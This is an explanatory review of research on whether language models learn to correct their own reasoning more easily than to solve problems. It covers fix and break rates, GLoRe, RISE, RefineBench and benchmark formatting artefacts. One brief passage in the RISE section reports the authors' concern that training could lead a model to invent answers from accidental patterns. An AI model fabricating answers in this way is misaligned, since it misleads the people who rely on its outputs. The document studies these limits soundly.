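# Whether language models learn to correct reasoning more easily than they learn to reason

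## What it means for correcting to be easier than solving

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem in the same way, so a mistake in the third line becomes part of the text that the fourth line depends on.

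Developers can address such errors by training the model to write correct solutions in the first place or by training it to repair flawed ones. The second task is called refinement here, and in it the model writes a new solution given the problem and an earlier attempt. If the model itself wrote that attempt, refinement is called self-correction. Researchers disagree about whether models learn refinement more easily than they learn to solve problems, partly because they use "easier" in different ways.

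### Learning to solve

Most of the experiments use problems that take several steps of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9. The written steps, which the paper calls a chain of thought, contain intermediate results that the model can use when it generates later tokens.

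Unlike prompting, supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further to imitate given texts. Given a problem with a worked solution, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the solution more probable. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* with GSM8K, a benchmark they built from 8,500 school word problems of two to eight steps each. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after this training, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer with no steps.

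The harder benchmark that recurs in this literature is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) scored models by comparing their final answer to each problem with the known correct answer. The models of the time got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems right.

Reinforcement learning needs only the reference answer. The model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes 16 outputs for each question and a program checks each final answer. Training then compares each output's score with the group's average, and the difference, divided by the group's standard deviation, sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. Accuracy on AIME,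 an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written reasoning in the training. This comparison within groups matters for refinement because the model can't learn from the correctness score when all 16 answers are wrong and therefore score the same.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combine well. The released DeepSeek-R1 was trained by alternating between them, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the second round of supervised fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, including the model's own best outputs.

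### Learning to refine

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model on three tasks together, using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. In solving, the model takes a question and produces an answer. In direct refinement, it takes a question and an answer and produces a better answer. The third task is refinement with a critique, a written account of what is wrong or right in the answer, added to the input.

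Training data for correction can also take almost no extra work to make. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took an ordinary fine-tuning set, inserted an earlier attempt between each question and its solution, and kept the solution as the target. The model had to replace the attempts that were wrong and keep those that were right.

The change is just as small under reinforcement learning. The model reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a new solution, which the program scores against the same reference answer. When the model works from scratch, it learns nothing from questions where all 16 of its solutions fail. Seeing a partly correct attempt could make some of these questions useful by helping one or two of the 16 succeed, but the attempt could equally lead all 16 to make the same mistake.

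A developer who trains a model in refinement must choose whose mistakes to put in the input, a choice that does not arise when training it to solve problems. The mistakes can come from another model, a person, a program that inserts errors, or the current version of the model being trained. Researchers call data from this last source on-policy. A model that has practised only on mistakes from other sources may not be good at correcting its own.

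### Two intuitions

Spotting an error is plausibly easier than avoiding it. Cobbe and colleagues assumed a version of this when they called verification a simpler task than generation. They also observed that a model writing from left to right cannot go back, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. A second pass provides a chance to revise. The necessary repair is also often small. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions from one model and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor flaw such as a calculator error or one missing step.

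The opposite intuition is about as strong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer to begin with. The same parameters that produced the mistake must now detect it, without any new information about the problem. If the model misread the question the first time, it may well misread it again, this time with a confidently worded wrong solution in its context.

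Whether correcting is easier than solving probably depends on the task. In the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to name some politicians born in New York. Such a list can be checked one name at a time, which is simpler than composing it. They conclude that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only when checking is exceptionally easy, and that many real tasks don't meet this condition. A multi-step word problem falls in between, because the arithmetic in each line is simple to check but it is harder to tell whether the line was the right thing to compute.

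### Three senses of "easier"

The claim that correcting is easier than solving can mean that language models can already correct reasoning without practice at refinement. If so, a model with only the usual training should improve its answers when prompted to. Prompting experiments test this, but a negative result is only weak evidence about what training could achieve.

The claim can also mean that models need less data or compute to learn refining than to learn solving. Testing this requires two training runs with equal data or compute, one on solving and one on refining, and few studies do this. The limited evidence on data does not look especially favourable. Kamoi and colleagues found that many methods that fine-tune a model to write feedback on answers used more than 100,000 examples, and that nobody had explored whether a small set would be enough.

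"Easier" can also mean that correcting needs weaker supervision than solving. A worked solution is strong supervision because it specifies every step. A reference answer is weaker, and a judgement that one text is better than another is weaker still. If a model could learn to repair solutions from supervision too weak to teach it to solve problems, that would matter a great deal for problems whose answers nobody knows. Most refinement training does not show this. For instance, the data that Yang and colleagues converted still contains a correct target for every question, as the data for solving does.

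Correcting can be easier than solving in one of these senses but not in another. A model might lack the skill at first but be easy to teach, or it might have the skill from the start but be hard to improve without an answer key. The experiments on refinement test different senses, so two results that seem to conflict may both be right.

### Counting repairs and damage

Refinement can also ruin a correct solution, and any measure of it has to count both effects. Let a be first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems solved before any refinement. Let f be the fix rate, the share of wrong attempts that refinement turns into right ones, and b the break rate, the share of right attempts that it turns into wrong ones. Refinement keeps a fraction 1 − b of the right attempts and repairs a fraction f of the wrong ones, so

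accuracy after refinement = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a leaves a gain of (1 − a)f − ab. Refinement therefore helps only if (1 − a)f exceeds ab.

If a model solves 60 of 100 problems at the first attempt, and refinement has a fix rate (f) of 25% and a break rate (b) of 10%, then refinement repairs 10 of the 40 wrong solutions and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, leaving 64 right. At the same rates, a model that starts with 80 right gains 5, loses 8 and ends with 77. Gains and losses cancel when first-attempt accuracy is f/(f + b), which is about 71% here.

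Measurements on GSM8K show the same pattern. Two rows of the table below come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which counts repairs and damage for 29 models, each on up to three benchmarks.

| Model | Measured by | First attempt | Fix rate | Break rate | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% |
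| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Zhang | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 92.1% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained for long written reasoning, fixed its errors at more than ten times the rate at which it broke correct answers, but its accuracy still fell because it fixed 27 answers and broke 31. Zhang capped its reasoning at 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts hit the cap, so these results don't show the model at its best. The more accurate a model already is, the higher the ratio of its fix rate to its break rate must be for refinement to raise accuracy. At 95% first-attempt accuracy, the fix rate has to exceed 19 times the break rate. Several 2024 models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so refinement can add almost nothing there.

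The 25-point gain in the top row may be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B is a slightly newer version of the model in the row below, yet it starts more than 50 points lower on the same benchmark. Most likely, Zhang's set-up drew weak first attempts from it. If so, much of the gain is improvement the model could have shown on its first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues ask for the best possible first attempts for this reason.

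A high fix rate means little without the break rate. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on wrong attempts paired with right answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the model fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but also broke 98.7% of its correct ones, because it had learned to flip the answer. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. Training on a mixture of right and wrong attempts worked much better. On GSM8K, refinement raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.2% for the model trained on the mixture, and from 39.3% to 40.3% for a model trained on ordinary solutions. The mixture mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The two models' fix rates were nearly the same, 18.4% and 17.7%, and almost all the difference came from their break rates, 10.1% and 24.8%.

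Fix rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model has its own pool of errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that a strong model makes few shallow errors, so most of the errors it has left to fix are deep. If so, a model's fix rate could fall even as its skill grows.

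If the two rates stay constant, the formula also applies to repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy then approaches the break-even point, f/(f + b), whatever the starting accuracy. In the example, accuracy rises from 60 to 64, then to about 66.6 and 68.3, and never passes 71.4. The paper's measurements over five rounds followed the predicted curve closely.

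### The price of a second attempt

Even a real gain does not show that the model corrected anything, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it by luck on a fresh attempt, without looking at the first. In the tests behind the table, Yang and colleagues prompted refinement only by asking the question again, so Llama 3 8B could have reached its 44.9% fix rate without locating any mistakes. A fair test would compare that rate with the share of the same failed problems that fresh attempts would solve.

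Refinement also uses extra compute. One round in the set-up of Huang and colleagues takes three calls to the model: an attempt, a review and a new answer. The same three calls could instead produce three independent attempts and a majority vote, which is a form of parallel sampling. If every attempt at every problem had a 60% chance of being right, which is an artificial assumption, a majority of the three would be correct 64.8% of the time, slightly better than the 64% that refinement achieved in the example. Actual problems differ in difficulty, which usually makes voting less effective than this, but controlling for compute can still eliminate a four-point gain.

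Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions. With nine responses per problem, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Using the same number of attempts does not always make a comparison fair, because refined attempts take more compute to produce. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over eight fresh solutions with a vote over eight solutions that the model had refined four times each. For one small model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 29.4% with the plain vote and 58.0% with the refined vote. But each round of refinement took three calls per solution, so the refined vote used 104 model calls and the plain vote used 8. The paper reports the extra compute separately. A gain that large may well remain when compute is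 matched, but the equal-sample comparison doesn't test this.

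## Finding a mistake and repairing it

The fix rate and the break rate measure the results of refinement, but they don't show which part of it a model fails at. A model has to recognise that a solution needs repair, find the step that contains the error and write something better. In *GLoRe* (2024), Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues call these skills knowing when, where and how to refine.

A model can have one of these skills and lack another. The Llama 2 model that flipped nearly every answer on BoolQ could easily refine a wrong answer, because a yes/no question has only one alternative, but it could not identify which answers needed refining. So one part of correcting may be easier than solving the problem, and another part may be harder.

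### When to refine

The early prompting experiments tested all three skills at once. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model in three roles and changed only the prompt. The model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then uses both to write a new version. The loop runs up to four times. The prompts contain examples of feedback that names a concrete fault and a remedy, such as replacing a slow loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

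The method worked well on tasks where quality was a matter of taste or coverage. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. But on mathematical word problems, the three models tested gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its maths solutions, although about 25% of them were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong solutions must have received this feedback. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain on maths exceeded 5 points.

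Huang and colleagues showed how much self-correction depends on outside feedback. Earlier studies had reported large gains on reasoning problems, but they had used the reference answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not break a correct one. Under that rule, two rounds of revision raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the reference answers and fell to 89.0% without them. Rewording the review request changed the size of the loss but did not produce a gain.

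The results with reference answers also exaggerate how well the models repair mistakes. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But a model that learns its choice is wrong can pick another. Two different blind guesses among the four remaining options would find the right one half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%, so elimination could account for nearly all of the improvement.

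### Where the error is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and repairing mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, including arithmetic and sorting words alphabetically, and recorded where the first mistake occurred in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from the list it was sorting. People without special expertise could find such mistakes, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. When a model was made to reason about each step separately, it more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

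The researchers then supplied the true location of each mistake and tested whether PaLM 2 could repair its own solutions. A program removed the faulty step and everything after it, made the model write a different step, and let it continue to an answer. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. When the program chose the location at random, it corrected 5% to 22%. On four of the five tasks, restarting from the true location also turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than restarting from a random one.

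This is good evidence that finding the mistake is a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that models are good at repair. Even when PaLM 2 was given the exact location of the mistake, most wrong answers stayed wrong. It also wrote the new step without the faulty one in its input, so the experiment measured how well it could solve the rest of a problem from a correct beginning, not refinement in the sense used here.

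Tyen and colleagues simulated verifiers of different quality and estimated that, in this set-up, the gains would outweigh the losses for most tasks once the verifier located 60% to 70% of mistakes correctly. They also trained a small model to locate mistakes, using four of the tasks for training and the fifth for testing. It beat the prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five, for example by 37.7% to 18.0% on tracking shuffled objects, but remained well below the 60% to 70% needed.

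*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in students' solutions to mathematics problems, even when given a correct solution to compare against. If models missed errors only because they couldn't solve the problems themselves, the correct solution should have largely removed the difficulty. Finding errors therefore appears to be partly a separate ability from solving problems.

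### Separate training for each skill

Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for each skill instead of relying on prompts. Their only supervision was the reference answers to the training problems. (Another 2024 method, RISE, trains one model to both solve and revise.) Havrilla's team first improved the solver by having it write 96 solutions to each question and fine-tuning it on those that reached the right answer. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising, so refinement had to improve on a model that had already learned from the same reference answers.

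They trained an outcome verifier to decide when to refine. It predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. It was trained on the solver's own solutions, with every step labeled by the final result, so even sound early steps count as wrong if the answer is wrong. The verifier therefore learns how likely this particular solver is to succeed from each step. It judges finished solutions well but can misjudge single steps. If the solver nearly always fails at division, for example, the verifier will give a low score to any problem that needs division, even before the solver has written a line.

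The stepwise verifier, which decides where to refine, has less of this pessimism. From each step of a solution, the solver writes eight continuations. If at least one reaches the right answer, the step counts as right, and otherwise it counts as wrong. Suppose the solver has probability p of succeeding from some step. The outcome label for that step is then "right" with probability p, but the stepwise label is "right" with probability

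1 − (1 − p)⁸.

For a sound step from which the solver succeeds 20% of the time, the two probabilities are 20% and about 83%. On very hard problems, where the solver succeeds only 5% of the time, the method still labels a sound step as wrong in about two cases out of three. It can also label a faulty step as right if a continuation reaches the answer without using that step. To reduce such errors, the researchers required successful continuations to use earlier intermediate results.

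On GSM8K, the 13B stepwise verifier judged 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the outcome verifier. The test somewhat favours the stepwise verifier, because the same eight-continuation procedure produced both its training labels and the test labels. The outcome verifier judged final answers more accurately, at 85% compared with 80%, so Havrilla and colleagues used it to choose between finished solutions.

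The researchers trained one model to do both global and local refinement, using the same solutions that the verifiers had learned from. For global refinement, they paired a wrong solution with a right solution to the same question. The model read the question and the wrong solution and learned to write the right one, which could take a completely different approach. For local refinement, they found the first step labeled "wrong" and took a successful continuation from the step before it. The model read the wrong solution with a marker in front of the faulty step, and learned to keep the steps before the marker and replace the rest.

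Local refinement suits a draft that is nearly right, such as one with a slip in the last line, because it keeps the correct steps. Global refinement can be better when the steps so far are valid but lead to an operation that the model often gets wrong. For example, a model that often fails to divide by a fraction can start again and avoid the division, whereas with local refinement it has to attempt the division again.

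Applying the refiners to every draft barely helped. Global refinement lowered the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K and raised accuracy by at most one point elsewhere, and local refinement did only a little better. Yet global refinement fixed 28.1% of the 13B model's wrong drafts, and local refinement fixed 28.3%. Since 53% of the first drafts were correct, fixing 28.1% of the rest adds about 13 points. For the net gain to be one point or less, global refinement must have turned at least 23% of the correct drafts into wrong ones.

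The training data probably contributed to this, because every draft in it was wrong and the refiners were never trained to leave a correct solution alone. Yang and colleagues found that mixing in correct attempts teaches a model much of that restraint. GLoRe shows that a model can learn how to refine without learning when to, but it doesn't rule out a refiner learning both.

At least one of the two types of refinement fixed 41.2% of the wrong drafts, more than either type fixed by itself, so having both available clearly helped. But their successes overlapped more than Havrilla and colleagues suggest when they describe the problems that the two types solve as largely disjoint. The figures imply that both types fixed the same 15% or so of the wrong drafts, which is more than half of each type's total. If their successes had been statistically independent, the combined figure would have been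 higher, about 48%.

In the final system, the outcome verifier picked the most promising of the draft, the global refinement and the local refinement. This raised the 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. A perfect verifier would have reached about 72% choosing from the same three texts, so the verifier's wrong choices lowered accuracy by about seven points.

When the same verifier chose among three fresh solutions from the solver, accuracy was up to nine points lower than with refinement, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, fresh solutions compared much better with refinement. The comparison doesn't show whether refining is easier to learn than solving, because the refiner had received additional training that the solver had not, and no run used the same amount of extra data and compute to train the solver.

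### What guidance gives away

The experiments so far suggest that models repair mistakes much better once someone points out what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) tested this on 34 models and a wider range of work. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist averaging about ten yes/no questions, which GPT-4.1 uses to judge the answer. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

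The models had five turns, one for an initial answer and four to refine it. In one condition, nobody told them what to change. In the guided condition, they received the checklist items that their previous answer had failed. Without guidance, Llama-3.1-70B's score barely changed, from 4.7% to 4.6%, but the share of individual checklist items it satisfied fell from 35.0% to 29.1%. With guidance, its score rose from 4.7% to 69.7%.

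Stronger models showed the same contrast. Claude Opus 4.1 ended at 20.8% without guidance and 98.4% with it. Lee and colleagues also tested two models in an intermediate condition, showing them the whole checklist but not which items they had failed.

| Model | First attempt | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
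| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The table fits that conclusion, but the models may also have improved because the checklist contained information they lacked when they wrote the first attempt. A checklist directs attention to faults in a draft, but it also states what a good answer must contain. For most of the problems, only a reference answer was available, so language models drafted the checklist from that answer and the researchers revised it. An item can therefore contain information about the answer that is not in the question.

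Giving the model the checklist before its first attempt would help separate the two explanations. If that attempt scored about as well as the refined one, the gain would come from knowing the requirements, not from repairing a draft. The RefineBench comparison doesn't include a first attempt made with the checklist.

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of control on a Self-Refine task in which a model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original experiment, feedback about missing concepts raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the first prompt had no clear instruction to include every concept. When they added one, the first attempt reached 81.8% and refinement then lowered coverage to 75.1%, so the whole benefit of refinement had come from supplying the missing instruction.

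The same may not be true of RefineBench, where many problems are much harder than including a list of words. The last two columns of the table show roughly how much pointing out faults adds. Models see requirements in both conditions, but in only one do they learn which requirements their draft fails. Llama scored 21.5 points higher in that condition, and Gemini 18.9. So feedback on the draft probably helps, though by much less than the 65-point gain suggests. In a further test, models that received only half of the checklist items as feedback dealt well with those but still struggled with the rest.

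Mistakes look much harder to repair when the feedback gives less information. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions. The initial instructions required each question to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and not to copy a published test item. After the first attempt, the researchers told each model which questions had failed, had it explain the failure and write advice to itself, and asked for replacements.

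The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, so the models successfully replaced about 27% of the failed questions. In 97 of 120 classified failures, the replacement had the same kind of fault as the original. Some repeats would occur by coincidence, since there are only a few ways to fail, and the language models that judged the questions agreed only moderately with human raters. But most replacements failed even though the models had the requirements and information on which questions to replace. Inventing trick questions is a different task from fixing a proof or a calculation, so this result is a reason not to assume that repair is easy in general, but it doesn't measure how models repair reasoning.

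### When only the formatting improves

An apparent repair may not involve any reasoning at all. To score a benchmark, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and marks the problem wrong if it finds none. If a model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, and then states it in the revision, the benchmark records a fix. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent effect of self-correction arises in this way. They divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

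total change = change where both answers are readable + gain from answers that become readable − loss from answers that become unreadable.

Researchers tested self-correction without feedback in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and in Google's Gemma 4 12B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, self-correction raised the 9B Qwen model's accuracy by 14.5 points. Of that gain, 13.8 points came from questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised answer was readable, and only 0.7 points came from questions where both answers were readable.

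Formatting can also make refinement look harmful. With one set of prompts, refinement lowered the 4B Qwen model's GSM8K score by 6.8 points because many revisions ran out of tokens. With clearer prompts and a larger token limit, it raised the score by 1.0 point. Readable answers contributed −0.3 points to the change in both cases.

Counting only the readable answers leaves out problems on which the model failed to state an answer, and these may be the harder ones, where a second look could help. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of the first and revised solutions fixed and forced the model to add a final answer in a valid format to each. If the benefit of refinement came only from formatting, the gain should then shrink to the figure for readable answers. In the eight cases where format mattered most, the gain moved between 55% and 100% of the way to that figure, with a median of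 71%. For the 9B model on MMLU, it fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Formatting explains most of the effect there, but some real repair may remain. Short factual questions from TriviaQA were a clearer exception, since the 4B model gained 3.0 points on them when only readable answers were counted.

The researchers also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, self-correction appeared to add between 8.0 and 27.5 points, but the net gain among readable answers was zero in all five. These results are weak evidence about what large models can do, because between 22% and 49% of the models' first answers were unreadable, so the token limit strongly affected the scores. They do show that a large gain from a large model can be an artefact.

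Older results need the same check. Huang and colleagues added format instructions to make automatic scoring more precise, but they scored each answer only as right or wrong, so some answers recorded as going from right to wrong may only have lost the required format. The 25-point gain that Zhang measured for Llama 3.1 8B could likewise include answers that the model had failed to state the first time.

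### Small models and strong verifiers

Apart from formatting, small and larger models fail at self-correction in different ways. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most question-answering tests, so they did little damage but repaired almost nothing. The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 4.5% and 19.9%, and in five of their six tests these changes lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

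Some of the small models' changes were improvements. A verifier that always chose correctly between the old and new answers would have added up to 5.5 points over the better of always revising and never revising. The models' own confidence was not accurate enough for this. Chen and colleagues tried five measures of it, including the probability that a model assigned to its answer being true, and even the best measure for each test did not reliably add one point.

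A separate verifier can supply the missing judgement, as in GLoRe, but the model must still be able to write the repair. GLoRe's 7B and 13B verifiers were almost equally accurate on single steps in GSM8K, at 79% and 81%. The refiners differed more, with global and local refinement together fixing 28.0% of the 7B model's wrong drafts and 41.2% of the 13B model's. In RefineBench, when the feedback listed every failed item, Llama-3.1-8B passed only 30.1% of the problems by the fifth turn, less than half the 70B model's score.

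## RISE: training a model to improve its answer over several turns

In GLoRe, a separate verifier chooses between the draft and its refinements. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the need for a verifier in *Recursive Introspection*. Their method, RISE, trains a single model to answer a problem and then improve its answer over several attempts, called turns. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are weak by current standards, so the absolute scores matter less than how the gains were split between first attempts and revisions.

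### How RISE works

RISE takes ordinary problems with reference answers and treats each one as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action that earns a reward and leads to a new state. The state is all the text so far, and an action is a complete solution. After each solution, a program appends the message "The answer is incorrect. Please try again" and repeats the question. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the total reward over all turns.

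Each round of training begins with data collection. In round k, the current model makes up to k attempts at every training problem, stopping if it gets one right. If they all fail, the program adds a better solution at the end. In one version of RISE, a teacher (a stronger model such as GPT-3.5) reads the failed attempts and writes five solutions. In the other, the model itself writes 16. Either way, the program keeps a solution with the highest reward. The failed attempts are always the model's own, so the data is on-policy.

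The best of five or 16 solutions can still be wrong, so the fine-tuning gives more weight to the right ones. It maximises the sum, over all turns t, of

log π(yₜ | sₜ) · exp(rₜ/τ),

where π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to the solution yₜ after reading the text sₜ, and rₜ is the solution's reward. The constant τ controls how much more a right solution counts. With τ = 1 it counts about 2.7 times as much as a wrong one, and with τ = 0.5 about 7.4 times. In early runs this rule favoured easy problems, where most solutions were already right. Qu and colleagues therefore measured rewards relative to the average for the same problem, which gives extra weight to a success on a problem that the model usually fails.

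The next round collects new attempts from the improved model. Fine-tuning then restarts from the original model, using the data from all rounds so far. This worked better than continuing to train the latest version. The 7B models often failed to follow the format of the exchange, so the researchers usually began with a "boost" stage that trained the model to imitate multi-turn examples from a more capable model.

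At test time the model makes five attempts, and the final answer is chosen by majority vote. The message between turns always says that the last answer was wrong, even when it was right. In one example, Ryan plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days and 5 do not grow. The trained model first answered 25, which is correct. Its next four answers were 25, 35, 25 and 25, so the vote returned 25.

### Why revising might work where solving failed

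Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer to begin with. Qu and colleagues reply that a single prediction may lack the capacity to represent the right distribution over solutions, while a chain of predictions can represent it. When a model revises, the probability of a second solution y₂ to a problem x is a sum over all the first solutions y₁ that it might have written:

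p(y₂ | x) = Σ p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁).

The sum can represent distributions that neither factor could represent alone. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, makes a small slip 40% of the time and misreads the question 30% of the time. If its second answer is right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time in these three cases, it is right 27 + 20 + 3 = 50% of the time overall. The model has no new information about the problem, but it can use the text of its first attempt as extra working. Qu and colleagues compare this to diffusion models, which generate an image through many small corrections and can represent more complex distributions than models that generate it in one step.

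The RISE paper tested this idea by tracking how much probability the model gave to the reference solutions of 256 problems during training. The probability was always higher when the model used multi-turn data than when it predicted the solution directly from the question. This fits the capacity argument, but there is a simpler explanation. A wrong attempt often shares most of its text with the right solution, including the quantities and the layout, so it makes that solution easier to predict even if the model cannot locate the mistake. Higher probability on known solutions also does not necessarily mean better answers to new problems. In another experiment in the paper, a model that imitated only the teacher's data fitted that data better but did not improve on new problems.

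The argument applies to a longer first attempt as well as to revision, because either would give the model extra working. The test on 256 problems doesn't include a longer first attempt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, argue more generally for working in sequence. Drawing five independent solutions is equivalent to writing five in a row while ignoring the earlier ones. The best sequential strategy must therefore be at least as good as the best parallel one, but that doesn't guarantee that a given model will find it. Before any training, Llama-2-7B scored 11.1% on GSM8K when voting over five sequential attempts and 22.8% when voting over five independent ones, so seeing its earlier attempts made it much worse.

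Qu and colleagues do not expect RISE to help with questions that require facts the model never learned. Extra working can't supply a missing fact, and they expect the training would only encourage the model to invent answers based on accidental patterns in its earlier attempts. They did not test this. They think reasoning problems are different because a vote over several first attempts usually beats a single attempt, which suggests that the model can already reach the right answer. Self-correction may still help with some factual questions, since Chen and colleagues measured a 3-point gain from it on TriviaQA.

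### With a teacher, mostly better revision

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. Both votes use five answers, which the model writes in sequence for one vote and independently for the other.

| Model | Training | First attempt | Vote over five turns | Vote over five parallel samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 10.5% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Boost stage only | 32.9% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
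| Llama-2-7B | RISE with teacher, two rounds | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | 27.4% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B | RISE with teacher, one round | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RISE without teacher, one round | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 45.3% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
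| Llama-3-8B | RISE without teacher, one round | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

Most of the rise in Llama-2-7B's first-attempt accuracy came from the boost stage. The two on-policy rounds added 4.4 points to first-attempt accuracy and 15.8 points to the five-turn score. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B, whose first-attempt accuracy rose by 1.6 points while its five-turn score rose by 20.2. These are the results in the paper that most favour the view that models learn to refine answers more easily than they learn to solve problems.

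A fair test also needs a model trained on the same data to solve problems directly. Qu and colleagues came close to this comparison by extracting the teacher's solutions from the exchanges and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to write them right after the question. When trained on only the correct solutions, this model scored 27.4% on its first attempt and 34.0% over five turns, both well below RISE. Its best result, 42.2% with a parallel vote, was almost 13 points below RISE's five-turn score.

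However, the comparison probably overstates RISE's advantage. The RISE model also trained on its own attempts, including correct first attempts, so it had more text to learn from. The ordinary fine-tuning also looks weak, because the boost stage alone produced a first-attempt accuracy of 32.9%, and a better-tuned solver might have closed part of the gap. Still, the failed attempts themselves seem to help the model learn to revise. In a separate comparison, Qu and colleagues found that teacher solutions gave a higher five-turn score when placed after failed attempts than when placed right after the question.

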